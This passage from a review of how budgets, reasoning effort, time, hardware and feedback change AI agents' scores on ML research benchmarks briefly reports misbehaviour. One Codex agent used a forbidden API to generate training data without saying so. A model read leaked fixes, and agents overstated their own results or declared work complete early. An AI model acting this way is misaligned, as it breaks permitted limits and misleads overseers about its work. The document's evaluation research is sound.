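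Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a variant, ReAct-Super-Think, that made Opus 5.0 keep working while it waited for experiments. A Researcher can normally sleep until its experiment finishes, but in this scaffold it first had to generate 200,000 tokens, unless the experiment ended sooner. On six tasks, the variant was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as ordinary max effort, and its total cost was 53% higher.

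The transcripts show different behaviour. The agent often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed conditions for stopping an experiment. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.3 at ordinary max effort, although the two averages may not cover the same tasks. It also searched the literature much more widely, so some of the gain may have come from what it read rather than from longer thought.

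The 95% interval for the 1.38 estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18. That range includes a 14% loss, no effect and more than a doubling, so the experiment doesn't establish that the forced thinking helped. The steady rise from low to max makes a gain plausible, but it doesn't show whether the gain continues beyond max. If 1.38 is right, it equals about 1.4 months of progress on TasteVal's recent trend.

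TasteVal is also unusually favourable to long thinking, because thinking uses none of the 40 GPU hours and the limit on elapsed time rarely matters. The agents also see a validation score for each submission, and withholding it roughly halved the multiplier.

### Does splitting the work hide ability?

A Researcher that can't see the code might miss things that would have improved its next experiment. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 act as both Researcher and Coder in Claude Code. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder.

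The split version's multiplier was 1.05 times the single agent's, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.67. There is no sign that the split lowers scores, but it could still reduce the multiplier by up to about 30%. The comparison also isn't perfectly matched, because the single agent wrote its code at max effort and the separate Coder worked at high effort.

The two versions scored similarly but worked quite differently. The single agent did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to respond to noise in the validation score. Its model fees were $101 per run, compared with $190 for the split version, whose fees also cover the Coder and the monitors.

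### Effort when the agent also writes the code

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest sweep of reasoning effort on ML research. In each of ten tasks, an agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm in an existing research project. The evaluators then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours. A score of 0.1 means the result matches the original algorithm, and 1 is the theoretical optimum.

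Across all systems, the mean score rose from 0.094 at the lowest effort to 0.196 at the highest, but those two averages cover different models because only OpenAI's Codex scaffold offers the lowest level. The table therefore averages the published scores of only the three GPT-5.6 models in Codex. The last column leaves out one task, in which the agent must train a small model to solve board puzzles.

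| Effort | All ten tasks | Without the puzzle task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | 0.097 |
| Low | 0.128 | 0.107 |
| Medium | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| High | 0.161 | 0.137 |
| Extra-high | 0.162 | 0.154 |
| Max | 0.204 | 0.153 |

The score across all ten tasks rises with each increase in reasoning effort. Without the puzzle task, the total gain is half as large, and nearly all of it is reached by medium effort. The puzzle task has this much influence because an agent that trains the model to imitate optimal moves can get a perfect score, while most others get less than 0.3.

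Chi and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to agents attempting more ambitious changes. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns, for instance through a new loss function, rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 64% at the highest. The rest changed only things like the length of training or the learning rate. Submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the others. But stronger systems made such changes more often, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the changes alone.

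Agents also did much more at higher effort levels. In Codex, the median number of evaluations an agent ran in its four hours rose from 4 to 16, and the median cost per task rose from $1.69 to $34.60. Some of the gain came from more runs producing a usable model. Nineteen of the 290 runs scored zero because they didn't produce one, and 12 of those were at the two lowest effort levels. Because the agents acted more as well as thinking more, the sweep measures the effect of the whole effort setting, not of longer reasoning alone.

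A study by He and colleagues found a much weaker effect on a narrower problem. Their agents, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, built models of how people behave in a word game, either predicting each player's next action or simulating whole games. Across 140 valid runs, raising effort from the lowest of three levels to the highest increased the median number of new tokens from 29,400 to 91,600 for Claude and from 69,600 to 170,500 for GPT-5.5. At the highest level, both agents wrote scripts of about 260 lines, up from 165 and 127 at the lowest.

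Each run aimed at one of four metrics. The estimated trend with effort was positive for all four, but none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. He and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. The agents often overestimated how good their own simulations were, and this tendency showed no sign of shrinking as effort rose.

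### When more thinking lowers the score

On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 at medium reasoning effort, compared with 15.5 at low and 17.2 at high. The high-effort runs used almost twice as many tokens as the medium ones. Rank and colleagues believe the high-effort runs scored lower than the medium ones because they filled the context window more often.

Everything the agent writes and reads takes up space in that window. If each turn adds h tokens of thinking and o tokens of commands and output, a window of W tokens lasts for about

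W / (h + o)

turns. Suppose that W is 400,000, the size of this model's window, and o is 4,000. With 1,000 tokens of thinking per turn, the window lasts 80 turns. With 6,000, it lasts 40. The scaffold then has to compact the history, which means replacing older text with a summary, and the summary may leave out a failed experiment or a rule. The effect is smaller in scaffolds that discard old thinking anyway.

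In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API. Around the seventh hour it did so anyway, without mentioning the rule, which had probably dropped out of its context.

Compaction is a reasonable explanation for the lower score at high effort, but Rank and colleagues didn't test it by, for example, giving the model a larger context window. Lack of time can't be the reason, because the high-effort runs ended after about five and a half of their ten hours. The drop may also be due to chance, since the 2.5-point difference is only about 1.6 standard errors if each average comes from three runs. The newer GPT-5.3 Codex instead improved from 13.8 at medium effort to 17.8 at high, while using 2.8 times as many tokens.

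*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis outside ML research, provides more evidence about context limits. All 65 runs that exhausted the context window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models. Qwen's score rose from 21.1 at low reasoning effort to 26.3 at medium, then fell to 24.4 at high, a drop within the margin of error. The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort.

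Thinking can also use up time that the agent needs for experiments. This matters more under tight time limits and less when training runs are long. *Timely Machine* (2026) found that running code takes up most of the time on tasks adapted from MLE-bench. In *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026), which is outside ML research, Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean score rose from 0.27 at low effort to 0.48 at medium and stayed there at high. The median rose from 0.33 at medium to 0.50 at high, so the model did better on the typical task at high effort but did badly on a few.

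On one of the tasks, identifying top quarks, the evaluators extended the limits. All three high-effort runs then scored about 0.94, whereas some runs had gone badly under the normal limits. Low-effort runs didn't change, because those agents stopped before reaching even the normal limits. This would make sense if the normal limits had been cutting off long runs, but three runs are weak evidence. If one run in seven normally goes wrong, three in a row will go well 63% of the time by chance.

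Some apparent losses from longer reasoning have little to do with the reasoning itself. In AI4AI-Bench, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.288 at medium effort and 0.225 at max. The drop comes from the puzzle task, where Opus 5 got a perfect score at medium and 0.169 at max, with one run at each level. On the other nine tasks, max effort was the best setting, averaging 0.231 compared with 0.209 at medium. Scores can vary widely between runs at the same effort. In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a test of particle physics analysis, three such runs of Claude Opus 5.5 reached between 8% and 89% of an expert's result.

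Higher effort can also raise a score by making a model more likely to find leaked answers. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks where the project's history contained the correct fix. The model read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. An ML research test with leaked answers could overstate the benefit of longer reasoning in the same way.

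To find a model's best score, an evaluator therefore has to try several effort levels, because the highest may not score best. Sun and colleagues propose starting at the lowest level and moving up only after a failure. On their benchmarks, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level. But the method requires a reliable check after each attempt, and some of its success comes from retrying with oracle feedback rather than from changing the effort level.

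## What happens when agents get more tokens and more time?

Higher reasoning effort changes how an agent uses its budget. Evaluators can also make the run longer by raising the token cap, allowing more hours, letting the agent submit again after its first answer, or using context compaction, which replaces old turns with a summary.

A higher token cap may do nothing without compaction. A model rereads its context at every turn, so if each turn adds a tokens, n turns use about

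a · n² / 2

tokens in total. If a is 4,000, a model with a 200,000-token context window fills it after 50 turns, having used about 5 million tokens. Raising the cap from 5 million to 50 million would then make no difference. Compaction frees most of the window, so the run can continue, and its cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

An evaluator can use a budget of B tokens for one long run (serial) or split it across k runs of B/k tokens each (parallel), as with the hours on RE-Bench.

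### Seven benchmarks with large token budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AISI published the broadest study of longer runs. It covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, with caps of 5 to 100 million tokens per run and five runs per task. On five of the benchmarks, they ran six models with and without feedback on whether each submission was correct. The data for the other two, both in cybersecurity, came from earlier AISI tests.

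The main experiment used one simple scaffold. It compacted the context at 130,000 tokens and allowed up to 999 submissions, but ended the run if a separate model judged that the agent was repeatedly submitting the same answer.

The result is a capability curve, a score drawn as a function of the budget:

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · [κᵢ ≤ t].

Here sᵢ is the best score run i reached, κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used when it reached that score, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs gives the score at every smaller budget. The curve cannot fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.

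The table shows the average gain from the largest budget in common use to the cap in the study.

| Benchmark | Field | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
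| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the first two benchmarks rose little because evaluators already run them with large budgets. AISI's companion article, *More compute, more capability*, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a rise of about 25% on these two benchmarks by 10 million. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less reliable than it looks, because the study used only 12 problems and the gain amounts to fewer than two of them.

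In cybersecurity, models solved some tasks only with very large token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

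To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget,

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

and called growth weak if g was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the cap, as were all ten models on AISI's set of short hacking challenges. On HealthBench, all six had flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. The threshold is easy to pass, however. With 12 problems and five runs of each, a single success in the second half of the budget is enough for a model to count as still improving on FrontierMath.

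### Why newer models gained more

McFadyen and colleagues split progress between model generations into reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs). Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on five, but more efficient on only four.

Harder tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the scores of newer models that could have solved them but doesn't affect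 older models that couldn't solve them at any budget.

Newer models' success rates rose clearly faster with extra tokens on only three of the six benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, the link between how new a model was and how fast it improved was weak or absent.

Newer models also gained less from splitting a token budget across several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with pass@10 for runs a tenth as long. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 0.67 to 0.70 on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, it helped only when the total budget was close to the 30-million-token cap, because with smaller budgets each short run ended before it made any progress. The advantage of splitting shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath the three newest models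 scored higher with one long run.

### Faster progress at larger budgets

A low token cap makes progress look slower if it holds back newer models most. AISI tracks cybersecurity capability with a time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best current models, the horizon is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in horizons across models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

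AISI previously estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. If that rate held over the past year, a trend 60% steeper would mean doubling every 2.9 months. With the same models and tasks, the horizon would then grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. Even 50 million tokens may be too few, since the latest models scored higher with 100 million or more.

### What would have to carry over to ML research

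None of the seven benchmarks tests ML research. Expecting the same gains on ML research tests means assuming that agents run short of tokens, but on many of those tests they run out of hours or GPU time first. For example, the Claude Opus 4.5 run on PostTrainBench used more than nine of its ten hours but only $4.62 in model fees.

It also assumes that agents can tell whether their work is good. AISI expects more tokens to help most where an agent can check its work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A researcher training a model usually gets a noisy validation score instead. A capability curve is based on the best answer an agent has submitted, so a gain from more tokens would appear only if the agent chose to submit the better work.

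### More hours on ML research tests

In 2024, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o in the AIDE scaffold 100 hours per MLE-bench competition instead of 24 and raised AIDE's cap on candidate programs from 500 to 5,000. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. Many of the medals came in the first couple of hours, and the medal count sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a medal-winning program with a worse one.

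Newer scaffolds have gained more from extra time. On OpenAI's leaderboard for MLE-bench, the PiEvolve scaffold scores 52.0% with 12 hours and 61.3% with 24, using the same mix of models. Most of the gain came from medium-difficulty competitions, where its medal rate rose from 45.6% to 58.8%. Both scores count missing runs as failures, so some of the difference could come from fewer missing runs at 24 hours. Another scaffold, MLEvolve, scores 61.3% with 12 hours, so choosing a better scaffold can raise the score as much as doubling the time.

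Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 for 72 hours on each of 30 MLE-bench competitions and scored its progress along the way. These are the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight GPUs.

| Measure | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Medal rate (%) | 54.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| Gold medal rate (%) | 28.9 | 41.1 | 52.2 |

AIRA2's average percentile rank barely improved in the two days after hour 24, but its gold medal rate rose by 11 points, about as much as between hours 3 and 24. An agent can therefore keep improving while its average percentile rank looks flat, because moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile adds little to the average but may turn a bronze medal into a gold.

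Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula for predicting the percentile rank from the number of parallel workers N and the hours t:

P = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1).

The formula closely fits AIRA2's results with the older Gemini 3 Pro (R² = 0.98). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, β was kept and α and γ were refitted on runs with one and two workers. With those constants and base-10 logarithms, the formula gives about 62 for eight workers after 3 hours and 87 after 72 hours, compared with measured values of 71.7 and 83.1. It predicts the general rise but not how early the curve flattened, so using it to extrapolate from a short run could overstate the result of a long one.

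Time limits matter most when they are very short for the task. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well agents write data for improving AI models. One agent, Kimi K3, scored 0.184 with its usual 45 minutes and 0.541 with three hours. On the tasks based on Terminal-Bench, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.44. An evaluator who saw only the 45-minute result could have concluded that the agent was almost incapable of this work.

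*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gave ten open-weight models 4, 10 and 20 minutes on four Kaggle competitions with tabular data. In 23 of the 40 combinations of model and competition, results never got worse with more time. Chance would produce only about seven such combinations, but results still got worse at least once in the other 17. The instructions also changed with the time limit, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of time. Pinchuk reports that average performance rose too, but this is hard to interpret because scores are scaled between the worst and best models separately at each time limit. If every model improved equally, the average wouldn't change.

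### One long run or several short ones in ML research

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares one long run with two shorter ones on an ML task called Graph Node Classification. Across 101 runs of 12 hours, the average best score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. When the same 12 hours were split into two independent six-hour runs, the better of the two averaged 57.6.

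However, the six-hour scores come from agents that expected to have twelve hours, and agents adjust to the time limit. Brilliantov and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro under several time limits with almost identical prompts, and its score at a given hour varied significantly with the limit. An agent with a six-hour limit might work faster and score higher by hour six, in which case the comparison understates the advantage of short runs.

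On MLE-bench, independent attempts look less useful. With Gemini 3 Pro and 24 GPU-hours, AIRA2 reached a percentile rank of 56.8 with one worker running for 24 hours, 54.7 with eight workers making independent attempts for three hours each, and 59.9 when the eight workers built on one another's programs. Each figure has a standard error of almost four points, so the order is uncertain. But the lead of the eight sharing workers over the single worker grew from 3.1 points at 24 GPU-hours to 7.5 points at 144.

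A more general study of agents, not specific to ML research, measures when a long run stops being better than restarting. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo, the rating system from chess, as its scale. Suppose one side makes k independent attempts at a problem and the other makes one, all with the same agent. Each of the k + 1 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with probability k/(k + 1), or odds of k to 1. Its Elo lead is therefore

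400 · log₁₀ k,

and each doubling of the number of attempts adds about 120 points. A long run is worth continuing if it gains faster than that. On four open-ended benchmarks, Claude Code and Codex did not do so after the first few compactions. One possible reason is that the summaries lose much of what the agent has learned, which removes the main advantage of a long run.

### Agents that stop early

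A longer time limit doesn't help agents that stop early, and Rank and colleagues found that many agents on PostTrainBench stopped long before their ten hours were up. According to joelbkr, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-5 Codex models worked for around two to four hours on average. In Rank and colleagues' test of reasoning effort, GPT-5.3 Codex stopped even earlier, after 53 minutes at medium effort and an hour and 39 minutes at high effort.

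Within each scaffold, agents that worked longer tended to score higher. Rank and colleagues suggest that getting agents to use their full time could raise scores. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because a stronger model may both work longer and train better models. The blogger thinkingaides points out in *To Train or To Game* that Claude Opus 4.6, the top agent in Rank and colleagues' paper, used almost all of its ten hours.

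Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents averaged 10% to 12%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours. The researchers also tried 20-hour limits but dropped them because agents often stopped before hour ten despite having time left.

Prompting can keep agents working when they would otherwise stop early. According to a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 got a manual prompt to continue whenever it stopped early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) quotes this note and describes the same problem in two long research projects. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model fees unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper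 again. The study suggests that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in a few hours. The prompts to GPT-5.5 are in effect a change of scaffold, so its score isn't directly comparable with those of agents that were allowed to stop early.

An agent can also keep working without making progress. In one of the two projects, the agent ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it never revised its approach again.

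### Is the plateau real?

A flat curve may mean the model can do no better, or that something in the test prevented further progress. Run logs often show which explanation is more likely, and a small experiment can then test it.

| Possible cause | Sign in the logs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Turn cap or timeout | Many runs end at the limit while still making progress | Raise the limit |
| Full context | Runs end when the window fills, or the agent repeats failed experiments after compaction | Use a larger window or better summaries |
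| Early stopping | Much of the budget remains | Prompt the agent to continue |
| Poor selection | The agent's best submission improves, but the one it chooses doesn't | Use the same validation procedure throughout |
| Limit of one run | The agent stays busy but makes no progress | Start new runs |

If none of these changes helps, a real plateau becomes more likely, at least for that model and kind of scaffold. On AutoDataBench, the time limit was clearly the cause, since the score nearly tripled when the limit rose. In AIRA2, the cause was selection. When agents graded their own programs, their percentile rank was no higher after 72 hours than after 24. On Graph Node Classification, individual runs had levelled off, but a second run often did better, so the model had not reached its limit.

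The reasons runs ended also help explain AISI's curves. Without feedback, 34% of TerminalBench runs used all their tokens, so the cap was still limiting some of them. Only 6% of FrontierMath runs used all their tokens, and the other 94% ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Some of those answers were correct, and in other cases the model had probably run out of ideas. A higher token cap would not have changed these runs, though a scaffold that pushed the model to try a new approach might have.

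Even while a curve is still rising, more budget may be poor value. AISI and Irregular measure this with

cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successes.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of runs at $1 per run, 30% at $2 and 36% at $5. The average cost per success is then $10, $6.67 and $13.89, respectively. The $2 budget is the cheapest per success, but an evaluator who stopped there would miss a sixth of the successes the agent achieves at $5.

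## How do hardware, money, internet access and score feedback change results?

Extra tokens and hours help only if the environment gives an agent something useful to do with them. An affordance is something the environment lets the agent use, such as a GPU, money, the internet or a score on its own work. Tests of ML research differ widely in which affordances they provide, and only a few experiments have changed one affordance while keeping everything else fixed.

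### Hardware

A faster machine lets an agent run more experiments, or train larger models, in the same time. In 2024, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in the AIDE scaffold on three machines that differed only in their GPUs. They tested whether the medal rate would change and whether the agent would adapt, for example by training smaller models when it had no GPU.

| Hardware | Seeds | Medal rate (%) |
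|---|---|---|
| No GPU | 3 | 9.1 ± 1.0 |
| One A10 GPU (the standard) | 36 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| Two A10 GPUs | 3 | 10.2 ± 2.0 |

GPT-4o did as well without a GPU as with one. Based on the standard errors, the 95% interval for the first GPU's effect on the medal rate is −2.6 to +1.8 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. For the second GPU, the interval is −2.5 to +5.5 points. A gain of 5.5 points would be more than half the standard score, so three seeds were too few to show that the second GPU made no difference.

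Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU, which may explain why the differences were small. A training program normally runs on one GPU unless its code says otherwise, so the second one probably sat idle. Agents also rarely considered how long their code would take, and some ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk and ended the run early. Nearly half of GPT-4o's attempts on the standard machine produced no valid submission, and adding a GPU would not fix failures caused by bugs.

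The result therefore reflects the agents of 2024 more than the value of hardware. The later AIRA2 scaffold assigns a GPU to each of its workers instead of relying on the model to use them, and it won far more medals with eight GPUs than with one.

More GPUs are not the same as more hours, however. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. TasteVal gives every run a single H100 and allows one experiment at a time, so it measures only how well a model uses serial computing time.

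Differences in hardware also complicate comparisons on the same benchmark. *ScienceFlow* allowed up to two GPUs, 16 to 32 processor cores and 256 GB of memory per MLE-bench run, while the standard machine used for the original scores has one GPU, 36 cores and 440 GB. Nobody has measured how these differences affect the scaffold's 70.2% medal rate.

In some newer tests, deciding how to use the hardware is part of the research problem. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has six tasks on building the next generation of agents. One gives the agent 12 hours and four GB300 GPUs to continue training a small Llama model, so that it gains as much as possible from a later, fixed stage of reinforcement learning. Any trial experiment uses up time that the agent could have spent on the main training run. In the pre-training task, the agent must trade the size of the model against the amount of text it can process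 in the time allowed. Training takes roughly

6 · N · D

arithmetic operations for N parameters and D tokens, so a model twice as large gets about half as much text. An agent that ignored its hardware, as GPT-4o mostly did, would do badly on such tasks.

### Money

Induction Labs released FrontierML in October 2026 to test how well agents turn money into better models. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, a newsletter on AI research, the agent starts each of the 21 tasks with a task description, a few validation samples, 12 hours on a machine without a GPU, and a wallet holding $10, $50 or $200. It has to decide how much to spend on GPU time, data and tokens from other models. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn use in their cost estimates, $10 buys four hours and $200 buys 80.

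At the end, the agent submits a server that runs its model on an H100 with no network connection. The evaluators score it on a large hidden test set designed to differ from the validation samples. Agents solve the tasks in quite different ways. In one screenshot-generation task, the best agent fine-tuned an image-generation model, while other high-scoring agents had a language model write a program that draws the picture.

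Clark gives the results for the smallest and largest wallets, and EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) adds Claude's result with $50. The last column is the total gain divided by the 4.3 doublings between $10 and $200.

| | $10 | $50 | $200 | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | not given | 66.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 3.1 |
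| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | not given | 29.6 | 0.9 |

Clark calls these figures "boosts", which suggests improvement over a baseline, but EconoTimes reports them as scores. They seem more likely to be scores, because neither account mentions a baseline run without money.

Claude gained 3.0 points per doubling of the budget up to $50 and 3.2 after that, so its returns per doubling had not started to shrink by $200. Kimi gained 4.1 points in total, less than a third as much as Claude. Money only helps an agent that can use it to run a better experiment, and a failed training run costs as much as a successful one. That may be why Kimi gained so little, though neither account examines the reason. Claude's lead over Kimi therefore grows with the budget, from 19.9 points at $10 to 29.2 at $200. Neither account gives error bars, so Kimi's gain could be partly noise.

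The human researcher scored higher than Claude with the same wallet. Interpolating between Claude's results suggests it would need about $110 to match what the human achieved with $10. METR (2026) describes current agents as better than humans at low budgets and worse at high ones, and calls the point where the two curves cross the agent's expenditure horizon. The two findings need not conflict, because METR counts spending on people as well as on machines, while FrontierML's wallet evidently leaves out the researcher's pay. TasteVal estimates an expert's salary at $119 an hour, so $10 would buy about five minutes of work. If the researcher spent one eight-hour day on a task, pay would add $952 to the cost. Claude with $200 might then be the cheaper way to reach a score in the high fifties, depending on its model fees.

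These results are separate from those of Synthetic Sciences' benchmark, which is also called FrontierML. That benchmark gives agents 12 hours and access to H100s for 25 research challenges, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

### Internet access

ML researchers constantly look up papers, documentation, datasets and pre-trained models, so a test without internet access is unrealistic. But many tests use public competitions or published papers, whose solutions are also online, so an agent searching for a good method may find a solution to the test itself.

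MLE-bench forbids agents to view solutions online. Chan and colleagues provide two tools to enforce its rules. One uses GPT-4o to check the agent's logs for violations, such as using unauthorised resources, calling another language model for help or writing predictions by hand. The other compares the agent's code with the competition's top 50 public notebooks, and disqualifies the attempt and flags it for review if the similarity exceeds 60%. This should catch copied code, but it could miss an agent that read a winner's description and wrote its own version. The benchmark accepts results from agents with different set-ups, so Chan and colleagues also ask developers to report whether their agent had internet access.

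PaperBench bans each paper's original code, which would give away most of the work. Singularity-Bench cuts off internet access to keep agents from reaching existing solutions. TasteVal lets agents use the internet, but Jaffe and Sherburn wrote its tasks from scratch, checked that solutions to similar problems don't transfer easily, and keep the tasks secret. This preserves more of a researcher's normal working conditions, but each task took about 30 hours to design and build, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

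Some scaffolds make web search a central step. MLE-STAR, for example, searches for suitable models before it writes its first program. Search could help when the language model's training data is older than the best method for a task. But a medal rate for the whole scaffold doesn't show how much search contributed, or whether it found general methods or solutions to the same competition. Separating these effects would require running the same agent with search, without search, and with search that filters out pages about the task.

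The closest evidence on leaked answers comes from software engineering. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell sharply when Sun and colleagues removed the projects' history and restricted internet access. Most of the drop probably occurred because the model could no longer find existing fixes, but the restrictions may also have blocked access to legitimate documentation.

ARIA, a British research funding agency, ran into a similar problem outside ML research. It tests models in simulated worlds where they have to discover how things work, and found in early runs that capable agents use any source of information the environment leaves accessible. Removing information that agents shouldn't use is therefore a better protection than telling them not to look for it.

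### Feedback during the run

Scoring an agent's work helps it decide which direction to explore next and which finished attempt to submit. MLE-bench withholds such scores, whereas TasteVal shows the model a validation score for every submission. The validation data comes from the same distribution as the test data, so this score is a good predictor of the final result.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much models depend on score feedback by making "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the model had no access to the validation data, the scores or the scoring program. They told the model that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and they described the goal in enough detail that success wouldn't depend on luck. Two models attempted each task six times. The table gives their compute multipliers relative to the best human expert.

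| Model | Score visible (95% interval) | Score withheld (95% interval) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64 to 1.85) | 0.54 (0.23 to 1.34) | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.28) | 0.057 (0.021 to 0.16) | 40% |

Neither drop is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the share kept runs from 19% to 104% for Opus 5.0 and from 13% to 110% for Opus 4.5, so both narrowly include 100%, which would mean no effect. The two models lost similar proportions, but they attempted the same four tasks, so this is weaker confirmation than if the tasks had been different. If the estimate is right, withholding the score set Opus 5.0 back by about three months of progress on TasteVal's recent trend.

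The newer model was about eight times as compute-efficient as the older one when both could see their scores, and about nine times when neither could. Feedback seems to have affected the scores much more than the gap between the two models. The comparison with humans is less fair, because the experts could see their scores. Experts working without scores might have needed more GPU time, so 0.54 probably understates how Opus 5.0 would compare with them under equal conditions.

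Both models built their own evaluation sets in almost every messy run. Opus 5.0 often assembled them from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data, which required internet access. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the test results poorly. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from poor evaluation sets, because it removed both the definition of the goal and the score feedback. Giving the model the scoring rule but no scores would separate the two effects.

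### Telling an agent whether it is right

Oracle feedback is stronger than a validation score. McFadyen and colleagues compared runs with and without it in their study of large token budgets, which covers no ML research. Without feedback, the model learned only that the program had saved its answer. With feedback, it learned whether the answer was right, or how much partial credit it earned on HealthBench, and the run ended at the first fully correct submission. In both conditions, the prompt invited the model to refine its answer or try something quite different.

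The table shows how far the success rate rose between the first submission and the best result the model reached, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback significantly raised the final success rate only on the first two benchmarks. It had by far the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools and so no other way to check an answer. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, models could run code and often find mistakes themselves. The lack of tools can't be the whole explanation, because models had none on HealthBench either, and feedback made no significant difference there.

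Feedback can also reduce the number of attempts models need. On TerminalBench, models took five submissions with feedback to achieve 90% of their gain, compared with 14 without it. Feedback can also make a larger budget more useful. Raising the token budget on Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 to 5 million added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

These comparisons probably understate how much feedback helps an agent that can submit only one answer, because even runs without feedback counted as successes if any submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission in those runs, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models, lacking the oracle feedback that would have shown them when to stop, often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

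The nearest equivalent in ML research is the AIRA experiment with MLE-bench's test scores, where most of the gain came from choosing better among finished programs.

### When agents exploit the score

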